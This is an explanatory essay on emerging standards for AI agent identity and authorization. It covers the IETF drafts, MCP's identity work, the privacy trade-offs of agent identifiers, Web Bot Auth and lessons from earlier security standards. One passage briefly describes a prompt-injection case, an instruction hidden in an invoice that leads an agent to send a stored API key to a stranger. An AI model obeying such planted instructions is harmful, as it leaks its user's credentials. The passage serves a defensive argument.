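Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that the auditing promised in the charter is useful only if it can identify who was responsible, but credentials from WIMSE and OAuth expire. Suppose Alice's company disputes a payment six months later, and its logs list agent 5077, which ran for one evening. Someone must have kept a record of who owned that agent. Ihsanullah asked whether any group had that job, and the minutes don't record an answer.

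### Discovery, and the AUDIT session in November

The July meeting also considered a group called Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (DAWN), which would standardise how one agent finds another and learns what it can do. According to *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* (Hayes, 2026), an AI-written news report, the charter was reviewed but not adopted. The report attributes this to competing proposals, including one from the Linux Foundation, and to reluctance among the IETF's own leaders, but this explanation is mostly inference. The steering group decides on charters after a session like this, so "deferred" is probably fairer than "rejected".

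A third proposal, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability* (AUDIT), is the most relevant to Alice. Kühlewind (2026) argued in her request for a session that agents working across several services and organisations make it hard to hold anyone accountable. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but AUDIT got a session at the November meeting in San Francisco.

The design behind it is in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), which argues that today's logs capture isolated events without consistently recording what the user intended, who delegated what to whom, or how permissions changed. The finance server may log a payment and the login system may log Alice's approval at six, but an auditor has to work out that they belong to the same task. An AUDIT standard would let the auditor follow the links between the two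 records.

The IETF's agenda for the session set aside half an hour to debate scope and ten minutes for questions to attendees. It included three use cases: an individual user, a company setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. It also excluded presentations of solutions, which suggests the chairs wanted people to agree on the problem before they started defending designs.

The November meeting produced no agreed standard for agent identity. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), a participant's account, describes discussions at the meeting but no decisions, on AUDIT or anything else. The OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session there about what an OAuth client identifier identifies, which may be a piece of software or one running copy of it. People haven't always been careful about the difference. If the invoice agent starts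 a sub-agent from the same software, the finance server might need to distinguish the copies, or it might only need to check what the caller is allowed to do. Flanagan thinks deciding when to use identity mechanisms, and what information to put in them, will be at least as hard as designing them.

### Four designs

Anyone may post a draft on the IETF's website, so a draft there isn't necessarily the IETF's own work. A draft expires after six months unless someone updates it. If a working group adopts it, its file name starts with `draft-ietf-` and the group takes control of the text. Finished documents are called RFCs, some of which are standards and others informational.

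The Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) is the framework by Kasselman and colleagues. Its main claim is that an agent is a workload, like any other program running in a data centre, and needs no identity system of its own. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article for identity professionals, concludes that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." In it, one of the framework's co-authors complains that new proposals kept reinventing token formats and basic concepts.

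For Alice, AIMS might combine her login, the agent's workload identity and OAuth with transaction tokens and Shared Signals, a standard from the OpenID Foundation. A transaction token carries the details of the job between internal services. If the login system cuts the agent off, it can use Shared Signals to notify the finance server straight away, so the server doesn't have to wait for the token to expire. The main attraction of AIMS is that every part already has a specification or a draft. But it inherits workload identity's weakness against prompt injection.

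Dick Hardt, who edited the published version of OAuth 2.0, proposes AAuth, a new protocol in which an agent has its own key and signs its requests, without having to register with each service first. Hardt told the July meeting that AAuth also has a "mission", which gives context to many separate interactions that serve one goal. Alice's mission might be to pay this month's unpaid invoices. If every request referred to that mission, she could in principle cancel it at eight without stopping the agents' other work. Hardie replied that a token showing that a request relates to a mission should stay separate from a token authorising an action. He was right, since a payment to a fraudster can also "relate to" paying invoices.

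**Rosenberg and White's AAuth.** Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White independently chose the same name for an extension to OAuth. It is designed for people who talk to an agent by phone or text message and have no browser in which to approve access. The agent collects identifying details in conversation and exchanges them for a token, with safeguards against the language model inventing details and gaining access to someone else's account. This would help a company that runs a call centre, but it would do little for Alice, who has a browser and is asleep.

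The Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) lets an administrator approve an agent platform once, after which new agents can get tokens on their first visit. Carleton posted the first version alone on 3 August. By 2 November the draft had five co-authors, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity. The platform must never reassign an agent's identifier, because a new agent with a retired agent's identifier could inherit its permissions. The service's own authorization server still decides what each agent may do. For agents that act for a user, WAG is meant to work with delegation standards, with the agent as the actor.

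| Draft | Approach | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Combines existing standards | WIMSE working group document; the July version aimed at informational status |
| AAuth (Hardt) | New protocol | Individual draft; input to OpenID Foundation work |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Extension to OAuth | Individual draft |
| WAG | Uses an existing OAuth grant for agents on a platform | Individual draft with no formal standing |
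| Identity assertion grant | Employer's login system approves access | OAuth working group document |

*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports where AIMS and the two AAuth proposals are now being developed. AIMS was still a personal draft in July, so its adoption by WIMSE is progress. The identity assertion grant took the same route a year earlier, in September 2025, when the OAuth group's first version, *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2025), replaced a personal draft. Even if the IETF publishes AIMS as an informational RFC, it would only be advice on how to combine other standards.

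### Who can publish a binding specification

None of these bodies can compel a private company to adopt a protocol, so "binding" can only mean a finished specification whose requirements apply to anyone who claims to follow it. The IETF, the OpenID Foundation and the W3C's formal working groups can publish such a specification, but W3C community groups can't.

The OpenID Foundation has a strong record, since OpenID Connect is behind many "sign in with" buttons. Its main publication on agents so far is South's October 2025 white paper, which *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) credits with recommending that delegated authority replace impersonation. A recommendation isn't enough to make two programs interoperable. Hardt's AAuth could lead to a specification at the foundation, but it is only an input to a group's work, and the group can change or discard any of it.

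Anyone can join a W3C community group for free, and the groups are a good place to try out ideas. One for agent protocols was meeting regularly in autumn 2025. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) shows that another, on digital credentials, spent much of a meeting on KYA-OS under its old name. Community group reports aren't W3C standards. A design can become a standard only by going through a working group, as decentralised identifiers did.

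NIST can write standards that US federal agencies must follow, and its guidance often influences private buyers. Its work on agents is at a much earlier stage. It has published the draft project plan and two blog posts, one in August making the case for a strong identity foundation and one in October titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). None of these sets requirements. But if the project shows that a particular combination of standards works in a real company, that could persuade buyers more than another draft would.

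### Is the IETF too slow?

The IETF took eight months to get from the Montreal meeting to a vote that sent the scope back for more work. In roughly the same period, A2A reached version 1.0 and MCP published two releases, the later of which undercut agentproto's plan for sessions. At the end of the July meeting, Grace Rachmany asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it picked the wrong framework. The question is fair, given that the IETF has been revising OAuth since 2020.

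But identity depends much less on agentproto than sessions do. The OAuth and WIMSE groups already exist, and companies can deploy a draft before the IETF finishes with it. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth group held a series of online meetings in September 2026, and scheduled more for October, to examine whether its old assumptions still hold for agents. Flanagan cautions that the group hasn't necessarily accepted the drafts on its agenda.

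WAG shows how quickly this work can reach products. *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that four months after WAG's first version, Anthropic announced a public beta of WAG support in Claude Tag and a private beta in Claude Managed Agents. Datadog and PostHog accept WAG in their MCP servers, and Okta is working on an integration. CVS Health uses WAG to connect agents to internal MCP servers.

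These early examples come from Anthropic's own announcement and include no figures on use. They do show that agreement takes longer than engineering. But the November draft still carried a notice that everything in it could change or be withdrawn, including the decision to have a separate document, and it disclaimed any "shipped or committed design". A product followed about five weeks later. A company that builds on WAG now may have to rebuild if the OAuth group prefers something else.

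### Duplicate drafts and choice of venue

Two proposals are named AAuth, so a customer who asks whether a vendor supports AAuth could mean either one. Other proposals overlap in content. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, by Huawei's Ni and Liu (2026), covers much of the same material as AIMS. At the July meeting, Kathleen Moriarty remarked in the chat that OAuth had been found not to fit agents, whereas AIMS holds that it fits quite well. If specialists disagree about that, a developer can't "use the existing standards" and expect everyone else to have chosen the same ones.

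The IETF also uses competing drafts to compare ideas, and drafts are easy to post, so counting them exaggerates the problem. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between those two bodies than she expected. Duplication would matter if two finished specifications did the same job, but no one has published such a pair yet. That outcome is somewhat less likely now that WIMSE has adopted AIMS, because other authors have a common text to improve.

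The concern that companies shop for a favorable venue is harder to dismiss. Hardt's proposal is posted at the IETF and feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation. KYA-OS was presented to a W3C group and is based at the Decentralized Identity Foundation. This can be innocent, since proposers may simply be looking for people who know the subject. But a company that expects to lose an argument in one group can take its design to another, then tell customers that a standards body is working on it. Even an individual draft, which the IETF has not endorsed, gains some authority from its IETF file name.

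The open process gives only partial protection. Brian Campbell, Aaron Parecki and Nick Steele, who work for Ping Identity, Okta and OpenAI, co-wrote both AIMS and WAG. Their expertise is a good reason to include them, but their role also gives a small group of people from companies with products to sell a large influence over what the "neutral" option looks like. Outsiders can object for free, but they can't put a design into Claude during the discussion.

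### Where this view meets the maintainers'

Little disagreement remains about the design of the credential itself, since MCP's maintainers already want to build on IETF documents. The same people, including Carleton, also do much of the work. People from MCP contribute to the IETF's work as well. At the July meeting, Dapeng Liu of Alibaba reported that "David (from MCP)", presumably David Soria Parra, had proposed a change to the agentproto charter.

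They disagree about who should choose between unfinished designs. MCP's eight voters could put WAG into an extension next year, before the OAuth group has decided whether to adopt it. People who want to leave identity to the IETF would rather wait, or at least treat such an extension as a trial that a finished standard would replace. The drawback of waiting is that companies will go on pasting API keys in the meantime. A trial seems better, provided MCP's maintainers commit in advance to following the IETF's version if it differs.

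The IETF can't solve this alone either. According to its July slides, participants could "reference and coordinate with" MCP and A2A but not direct them. Even if the OAuth group agreed on how the invoice agent should pass Alice's authority to the sub-agent, both projects would still have to add that method to their own rules.

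## The case against identity features: complexity, privacy and control by issuers

Some critics would prefer that neither project add identity features. Developers who work alone object to the added complexity, privacy specialists worry about tracking, and digital rights groups worry about who will issue the identities. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

### A short script used to be enough

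MCP caught on because it was easy to use. *From Humans at the Screen to Processes in the Cloud* describes how a developer could at first write a short script, start a server and call it without any login. The mechanisms on the August 2026 roadmap require infrastructure that someone writing scripts on a laptop at home doesn't have. Workload identity needs a cloud platform to confirm the agent's identity, and the identity assertion grant needs an employer's login system.

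The July release also began retiring Roots, which let a client share local files with a server, and Sampling, which let a server use the client's language model. The essay sees this as a sign that MCP is no longer aimed at solo developers. When the roadmap was posted on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, the discussion drew 269 points, and the main complaint was over-engineering. One popular comment called building a custom protocol at launch "among the dumber things MCP has done". That criticism applies more to MCP as a whole than to the identity work, which mostly reuses standards developed elsewhere.

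Many of these critics would skip MCP. In the Hacker News thread *When does MCP make sense vs CLI?*, one commenter runs a whole development workflow through command-line tools, which are programs that a person or an agent starts by typing a name and some options. The agent learns unfamiliar options from the tool's help text. It can also filter one program's output through another program, whereas the model has to read all of an MCP server's answer. Musing, in *MCP is dead, apparently*, lists some prominent people on this side, including Perplexity's chief technology officer, who announced that the company was moving away from MCP internally.

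Other developers would have agents call ordinary web interfaces instead. Lane (2026), in *The MCP Roadmap Is An API Roadmap*, welcomes the Model Context Protocol's roadmap but observes that four of its five priorities are familiar problems in web interface design. A critic could fairly ask why anyone needs a new protocol to solve them again. The protocol's maintainers concede in the roadmap that when an agent connects to a server with a hundred tools, the model has to take in all hundred descriptions before the user asks anything, and that it tends to choose tools less well as the list grows.

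A developer who wants to reach a bank's server will have to support whatever identity features the bank requires, even if the protocol's maintainers call them optional.

A better reply is that command-line tools don't remove the identity problem. A tool that fetches Alice's invoices needs a credential too, often a key stored in a file, and an agent that can run any command can often open that file. An instruction hidden in an invoice could tell the agent to send the key to a stranger. In MCP, the client attaches the token to the request, so the token never needs to enter the model's context. Willison (2026) quotes a comment by Sean Lynch, who considers this separation MCP's real advantage over command-line tools. Lynch wonders whether the ideal MCP would be "just an auth gateway for the API and nothing else". If so, critics who want a smaller MCP should keep the authorization and drop most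 of the rest.

A solo developer can remember which keys are on one laptop, but nobody can do that for a company with thousands of employees. *7-28 Hands MCP to Platform Teams* (McLuckie, 2026) describes developers who connected a dozen servers to their coding agents before anyone responsible for the company's systems could ask a question. Musing likewise thinks the case against MCP sounds right for a developer at a laptop but fails once agents run more widely.

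Complexity is a strong objection to making identity features a core requirement, but a fairly weak one to offering them as an extension. The essay on MCP's history suggests a way to tell whether these features were worth building. If workload identity and DPoP are still drafts after two or three more releases, and most servers still accept users' own credentials, the shift to cloud agents with their own identities will have failed.

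### What two shops learn by comparing logs

The privacy objection is that identity features could expose people even when they work as intended. Flanagan worries that services could use agents' identifiers to connect a person's activities in different parts of life. Websites already track people, but an agent's request may also reveal what the person is trying to achieve and under what constraints.

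Suppose Alice has a personal shopping agent at home that shows every shop the same signed identifier, `agent-7f3c`. On Monday it compares prices at an online pharmacy and buys nothing. On Tuesday it buys a suit from an unrelated clothing shop.

| | Pharmacy's log | Clothing shop's log |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Monday, 8:10 p.m. | Tuesday, 7:45 p.m. |
| Agent | `agent-7f3c` | `agent-7f3c` |
| Request | Cheapest blood-sugar monitor under $40 | Navy suit, needed by Thursday for a job interview |
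| Customer | Not given | Alice, with her full name and home address |

Neither log reveals much by itself. But if both shops sell their logs to the same data broker, the broker can match the two rows by the agent's identifier. It then has the name and address of someone who may have diabetes and is looking for a new job. Alice never gave the pharmacy her name, and her current employer could buy the combined record.

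Without the identifier, the match would be much harder. Ordinary cookies differ at each shop, and an agent that runs in the cloud may share its internet address with thousands of other customers' agents. The signature makes things worse for Alice because the broker can use it to confirm that nobody else was using her agent's name.

Supporters have a good reason to want some identifier, though. If a thousand people share one company's agent and one of them abuses a website, the site may have to block all thousand. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that servers see the intermediary and not the user behind it. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against a single account behind a shared agent. A hash is a scrambled version of a value that is hard to reverse.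 Scrambling alone wouldn't protect Alice, because if every shop received the same hash, the broker could match on that instead.

### Identifiers that don't match

The simplest fix is a different identifier for each site. Alice's agent provider keeps a secret and combines it with the site's name to compute the identifier:

identifier = hash(secret for Alice's agent, name of the site)

The pharmacy might always see `a91e` and the clothing shop `52bd`. Each shop can recognise a returning agent and block it if it misbehaves, but nobody without the secret can tell that the two values belong to the same agent. The shops can still link the two values if Alice gives both shops the same email address.

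With per-site identifiers, however, the shops can't warn each other about an agent. Chan and colleagues wanted services to pool their reports about an agent that was spamming one forum after another. But the agent would have a different identifier on each forum, so only the provider could connect the complaints. The forums would have to trust the provider to investigate, and Alice would have to trust it with a record of everywhere her agent goes.

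Short-lived identifiers protect privacy more. If the agent gets a new one for each session, the pharmacy can't connect this Monday's visit to next Monday's. But it also can't ban an agent for longer than a session, and a well-behaved agent can't build up a reputation.

Selective disclosure limits what the agent reveals about Alice. An issuer checks several facts about her, scrambles each one separately and signs the whole list. Her agent can then unscramble only the fact a shop needs, such as that she is over 18, and leave her name and birthday hidden. But the issuer's signature is unique, so if the agent shows the same signed list to both shops, the broker can match the signatures. To prevent this, the issuer has to supply many single-use copies, or the agent has to use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

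Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, apply such proofs to agents and other bots:

1. The agent's operator registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether the operator meets a published policy. The policy might require a registered company or a $100 payment. The anchor then signs an endorsement.
2. When the agent first visits a site, it proves that it holds a valid endorsement without showing it. The site learns which anchor approved the agent and nothing else about it.
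3. The proof includes a code computed from the endorsement, the site and the current time window. If the agent applies again in the same window, the code comes out the same, so it can't collect a second allowance.
4. The site issues a credential that is good for a limited number of requests.

The site can stop any one agent from flooding it without learning which agent it is. But it can't keep a blocklist of individual agents or audit what a particular one did. Rescorla and Barnes also concede that attacks such as trying stolen passwords would be harder to spot, and that a bot could collect several credentials if registration were cheap. They describe the draft as early work that has not yet had much security analysis.

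| What the agent shows | What the two shops can match | What the shops give up |
|---|---|---|
| One lasting identifier | Every visit to either shop | Nothing |
| A different identifier for each site | Visits to the same shop | Warning each other about a bad agent |
| A new identifier for each session | Requests in one session | Lasting bans and reputations |
| An anonymous credential | Nothing beyond the anchor's approval | Blocklists and audits of individual agents |

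If an agent always uses the same identifier at the finance server, and Alice's employer keeps a record of which agent it belongs to, the employer can tell six months later which agent scheduled a payment. A session identifier or an anonymous credential wouldn't be enough by itself. The employer owns the server and already knows who Alice is, so she loses little privacy there by using a lasting identifier. The pharmacy has no comparable need, at least until her agent buys something.

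### Whoever issues the identity can refuse it

Anonymous credentials protect Alice from the shops by giving more power to the anchor. A site that can't judge an agent by its past behaviour has to rely on the anchor's approval, so an operator that no accepted anchor will approve gets no access. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) concedes a related problem with Privacy Pass, an anonymous token system the company uses billions of times a day. Sites cannot report whether a new issuer's tokens are any good, so new issuers struggle to establish themselves.

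Issuers already have some of this power. A service that gives Alice an API key can revoke it, slow the calls made with it or read the log of those calls. But losing that key locks her out of only one service, while losing an identity that most services require could lock her agent out of all of them.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Much of the argument about this power concerns Web Bot Auth, a method for bots to identify themselves to websites. An IETF working group has been developing it since October 2025. According to Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a visit from a shopping agent would go like this:

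1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed address on its website, say `shopbot.example`.
2. The agent adds three headers to its request. One gives the address `https://shopbot.example`. Another lists which parts of the request the signature covers, when it expires and which key made it. The third is the signature.
3. The site fetches the file, unless it has a recent copy, and checks the signature against the published key.
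4. The site decides what to do. It can admit the agent, limit its requests, charge it or block it. The protocol leaves this choice entirely to the site.

The operator doesn't have to register with anyone, and it can replace its key without losing its reputation because the address stays the same. Sites can also get the key from a client metadata document, the kind of file MCP clients publish, so one file could serve both purposes.

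A valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at `shopbot.example` signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether a user authorised the purchase. The signature may cover as little as the site's name and the key's address. Anyone who copies such a signature can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. They also advise against tying a key to an individual, since sites could use it to track that person.

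### Who would decide which agents get in?

EFF, a US digital rights group, accepts that aggressive bots can overload websites and calls protecting sites from them "a positive goal". But it objects to identifying each bot, because sites could then block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid. If sites admitted only bots on an approved list, they could demand licence fees that researchers, archivists and start-ups can't afford.

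Participants at an IETF meeting in Montreal in November 2025 raised similar concerns, according to the minutes (IETF (2025)). Daniel Gillmor described a bot from Consumer Reports, the US product-testing organisation, that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. Gillmor also feared that the effort would amount to a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper asked whether anyone really cared who a bot was, rather than how it behaved.

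Much of the worry is about Cloudflare, which helps websites deliver pages and filter traffic. Thibault Meunier works there, and his co-author works at Google. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare’s troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* cites surveys showing that about 20% of websites use Cloudflare. In July 2026, as *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* reports, the company introduced controls that block AI agents and training crawlers by default but allow search crawlers. Customers can change the setting, but many probably won't. One company's default could therefore affect a new agent more than anything in the IETF's text. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* makes this argument but concedes that the protocol isn't bad. New agents start at a disadvantage if the accepted sign of a good bot depends on one network's registry.

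The reply is that sites already block bots crudely, mostly by IP address. This also blocks innocent users who share the address and gives them little chance to find out why. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, points out that this especially hurts small operators. A bot on rented servers loses its reputation whenever its address changes, while a large company can own its addresses. A signature would let the small operator keep its reputation. Nottingham adds that some bot operators are powerful enough to pressure websites, so weakening the sites wouldn't necessarily help the weaker party.

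Sites can also refuse agents without any new standard. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Amazon deliberately blocks Meta's Muse agent. Other sites block agents by accident, with tests meant for malicious bots, even when the site's owner and the agent's maker are partners. Reliable signatures could at least reduce the accidental blocks.

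Both sides have a point, but mostly about different things. Web Bot Auth has no central issuer, and anyone with a website can publish a key. The danger comes from what large networks do with the signatures, which the IETF can't control. Meunier and Major write that a site can learn nothing about a sender from a missing signature and has no grounds to treat that sender differently. But Cloudflare or any other company could follow the protocol and still block every unsigned request.

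### What the IETF charter says about openness

Under the working group's charter, in IETF's *WG Action* of 23 October 2025, a document on operating practice will "address impacts on the openness of the web", and the group will consider the burden on bots and sites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". The wording on bottlenecks replaced a firmer rule in *DRAFT Charter*, an earlier version, which said that the design should not introduce any new "choke points" around bots' identity. The draft also asked for particular attention to barriers facing new bots.

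The IETF charter also scheduled the work on openness after the protocol, with the protocol due in April 2026 and the document on operating practice due in August. The protocol was still at its first working-group version in September.

The charter does bar the group from authenticating the person behind an agent or assigning reputations to particular bots. It also excludes interfaces meant for software, such as those between agents, so Web Bot Auth would apply when Alice's agent visits a shop's ordinary web pages but not when it uses MCP or A2A.

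The charter didn't settle the dispute. At the Montreal meeting, 12 days after the announcement, the chairs dropped the planned presentations and returned to the question of what problem the group was solving. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun" and that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. By July 2026, the anonymous design had as much time on the agenda as the signed one, 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026).

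### What the critics would accept

Few of these critics oppose every identity feature. Developers who write small scripts would probably be satisfied if local tools kept working without an identity and the identity extensions stayed optional. It would also help them if the official software development kits handled the checks, so that supporting an extension took a few lines of code.

Flanagan's condition is that a service should learn only what it needs. A shop, for example, can check that an agent has permission to spend $200 without learning whose agent it is. The agent would use a different identifier at each site unless the user chose otherwise, and it would not have to name the user to prove it has permission. Businesses could reasonably face stricter rules than individuals, since a company whose crawler makes millions of requests has a much weaker claim to anonymity than a person using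 a shopping agent.

On control, EFF accepts measures against overload, which leaves room for a system that limits how much a bot can do without revealing which bot it is. Rescorla and Barnes offer roughly such a system, provided sites accept anchors that small operators can afford. The Consumer Reports example adds the condition that unsigned bots can still read public pages at a reasonable rate.

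Cloudflare has proposed a test that its critics could use: anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device or browser, run any operating system and still get access to the web. If that becomes impossible because only certain manufacturers' devices can prove they are trustworthy, the company says, "we should stop". This promise would be easier to rely on if someone other than Cloudflare judged whether the test had been met.

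Alice's finance server would satisfy nearly all of these conditions today, since her employer runs both the agent and the server, and strangers never see the identifiers. The online pharmacy would satisfy them only if her agent could still compare prices there without revealing whose agent it was.

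## Do security features written into internet standards get used?

Supporters of a core requirement expect it to make everyone adopt the feature, while MCP's maintainers expect a useful extension to spread without being required. Older security features are a fair test of both expectations. The IETF required IPsec on IPv6 devices and left DNSSEC optional. US law pushed phone companies to sign caller identity. Browser makers pushed websites to adopt encryption that no standard required, and of these four efforts, only theirs came close to full adoption.

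### IPsec was compulsory on paper

IPsec encrypts or signs individual packets, the small pieces in which the internet carries data. IPv6 is the newer version of the internet's addressing system, and its designers hoped that every machine moving to it would also get IPsec. *IPv6 Node Requirements* (Loughney, 2006), the IETF's checklist for IPv6 devices, therefore made IPsec mandatory (a "MUST").

But two machines can't use IPsec until they share keys. The 2006 checklist required devices to let their owners enter keys by hand, but only recommended ("SHOULD") that they support an automatic way of agreeing on them. Entering keys by hand works for a permanent link between two offices, but not for a laptop that contacts hundreds of servers a day. A manufacturer could comply fully and still sell a device on which hardly anyone would use IPsec, and many manufacturers left IPsec out.

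*IPv6 Node Requirements* (Jankiewicz, Loughney and Narten, 2011), a new edition of the checklist, lowered the MUST to a SHOULD. By then, applications could protect their own traffic with TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, and some small devices needed a simpler approach. Its 2019 replacement kept the SHOULD.

Manufacturers had to implement IPsec, but their customers benefited only if the machine at the other end also had IPsec and a matching key. A manufacturer that left IPsec out lost few sales. TLS spread more easily because a developer could add it to one application without waiting for changes to the operating system.

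Figures on IPsec use are poor, partly because a device can include IPsec without using it. In an argument among network operators, Beckman (2015) asserted that the vast majority of IPv6 devices on the internet included IPsec. Even if that was right, it doesn't show how many used it. Nobody seems to publish a regular count of how much IPv6 traffic IPsec protects, and ordinary web traffic relies on TLS instead. IPsec did become common in company VPNs, where one organisation controls both ends and can set up the keys.

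MCP's conformance tests would have caught the devices that lacked IPsec. They wouldn't have helped with the owners who never turned it on.

### DNSSEC helps other people first

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as `finance.example` into a network address. An ordinary DNS answer has no signature, so an attacker who slips in a false answer can send Alice's agent to the wrong machine. With DNSSEC, the owner of a domain signs its records and gives a fingerprint of the public key to the registry above it, such as the one that runs `.com`. The registry signs that fingerprint, and the operators of the DNS root vouch for the registry's key. A resolver, the server that looks up names on a user's behalf, can then check the chain and return an error if any link fails.

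The IETF published the current version of DNSSEC in 2005, and the DNS root has been signed since 2010. Signing is optional for domain owners, and by the mid-2020s only around one `.com` name in twenty was signed. APNIC, the internet registry for Asia and the Pacific, estimated that roughly a third of users had resolvers that validated the signatures.

For many domain owners, not using DNSSEC is the sensible choice. The owner pays for it and takes a risk, because if a key expires or a fingerprint doesn't match, the domain becomes unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks DNSSEC. In 2021, Slack's attempt to turn on DNSSEC left some of its users unable to reach it for about a day. Most of the benefit goes to users whose resolvers check DNSSEC, but they can't see whether a domain is signed. A domain without DNSSEC loads normally in every browser, and if an attacker redirects a visitor, the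 HTTPS certificate usually exposes the fake site.

Price affects whether a security feature gets used. The Dutch registry gave the companies that sell `.nl` names a discount for each name signed under the same specification that `.com` uses, and well over half of `.nl` names are now signed.

### STIR/SHAKEN had a law behind it

Telephone caller identity is the case closest to agent identity, because the party starting the conversation has to prove who it is. Scammers often display a false number. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards from the IETF and the telephone industry, lets phone companies sign the number. Trusty (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, recalls that Congress called for its "speedy implementation" in the 2019 TRACED Act. Phone companies have been deploying it for about five years.

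The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US telecoms regulator, describes how phone companies authenticate calls. The company where the call starts creates a signed record containing its own name, the calling number and a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and knows the customer has the right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but can't confirm the right to the number, and a C means little more than that the call entered the network through that company. The record travels with the call, and the company at the other end checks the signature.

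TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives the latest figures, drawn from hundreds of phone companies that use its software. In August, 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share TransNexus has recorded since it began publishing monthly figures in April 2021. Almost half of calls still arrived unsigned, although a law backs the standard.

Much of the shortfall is technical. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls over internet technology, and the signed record is lost when a call crosses older equipment. TNS (2025), another vendor, found that 84% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% for calls that began elsewhere. According to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, eight companies told the regulator that older segments of the network were to blame, and five blamed A grades that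 callers didn't deserve.

The signatures also say less about the caller than the law's supporters hoped. TransNexus reported these figures for August:

| Grade | Share of calls | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The grades carry some information, since a C-grade call was about five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-grade one. TransNexus doesn't report what share of robocalls were signed, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Multiplying each grade's share of calls by its robocall rate and adding the results puts signed robocalls at about 1.4% of all calls. Robocalls overall were 3.2% of calls. If that 3.2% includes unsigned calls, which the wording leaves slightly unclear, a little over 40% of robocalls were signed. The true share could be higher, because the three grades add up to seven points less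 than the 54.8% total for signed calls.

Among the ten companies whose signed calls included the highest proportion of robocalls, 71% of signed calls had an A grade. The FCC quotes an explanation from Numeracle, a company that sells caller verification: "Originating carriers are compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity." The caller pays the company that awards the grade, but the person who answers the phone benefits from an accurate grade. In its February 2026 report, TNS says that confidence in A grades has fallen.

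In May 2026, the FCC proposed barring phone companies from accepting unsigned calls over internet-based networks and requiring them to investigate the companies that send them traffic. Targeting fairly few carriers could be enough, since one firm's analysis in the FCC's record found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had examined.

An AI platform that vouches for its customers' agents would face the same temptation as a phone company, because those customers pay it and the operators of the servers receiving the requests do not.

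### Browsers made certificates unavoidable

No standard ever required websites to use HTTPS. When the IETF revised the web's basic protocol in 2015, it left encryption optional, though the main browsers supported the new version only over encrypted connections. Site owners had to buy and renew certificates, while much of the benefit went to visitors. These conditions suggested that HTTPS would end up like DNSSEC.

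In 2015, fewer than half of the pages people opened in Chrome used HTTPS. By 2020, the share was around 95% or higher on most platforms, according to Google, and it has stayed there. Several things changed around that time. Google began favouring encrypted sites in search results in 2014. Let's Encrypt started giving out free certificates in late 2015 and automated their renewal. Chrome put a "Not secure" label on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords in January 2017, then on all unencrypted pages in July 2018. Browser makers also stopped unencrypted sites from using some features, such as reading a visitor's location.

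A site owner who ignored all this could watch customers leave. That isn't true of a domain owner who ignores DNSSEC.

Any certificate authority, a company that browsers trust to issue certificates, could issue one for any website. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created a false certificate for Google, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran. Google had no routine way to find out that the certificate existed.

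Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed and the IETF published as an experimental document in 2013, puts certificates in public logs:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary copy to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to publish the entry within a set time, typically 24 hours.
3. The authority includes the receipts in the finished certificate.
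4. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the receipts. If there aren't enough from logs it recognises, it shows a full-page error instead of the site.
5. Site owners and researchers watch the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

The log has a single fingerprint computed from all its entries, so anyone who had kept an earlier fingerprint could catch an operator who deleted or altered an old entry.

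Browsers enforced this, although the IETF document did not require anyone to do it. In 2015 Chrome began requiring receipts for extended validation certificates, a more expensive kind that names the company behind a site. It then required them for every certificate issued after April 2018. Apple followed in October 2018 and Firefox in 2025. Nearly every new certificate for a public website is now in the logs, because a certificate without receipts fails in the browsers most people use.

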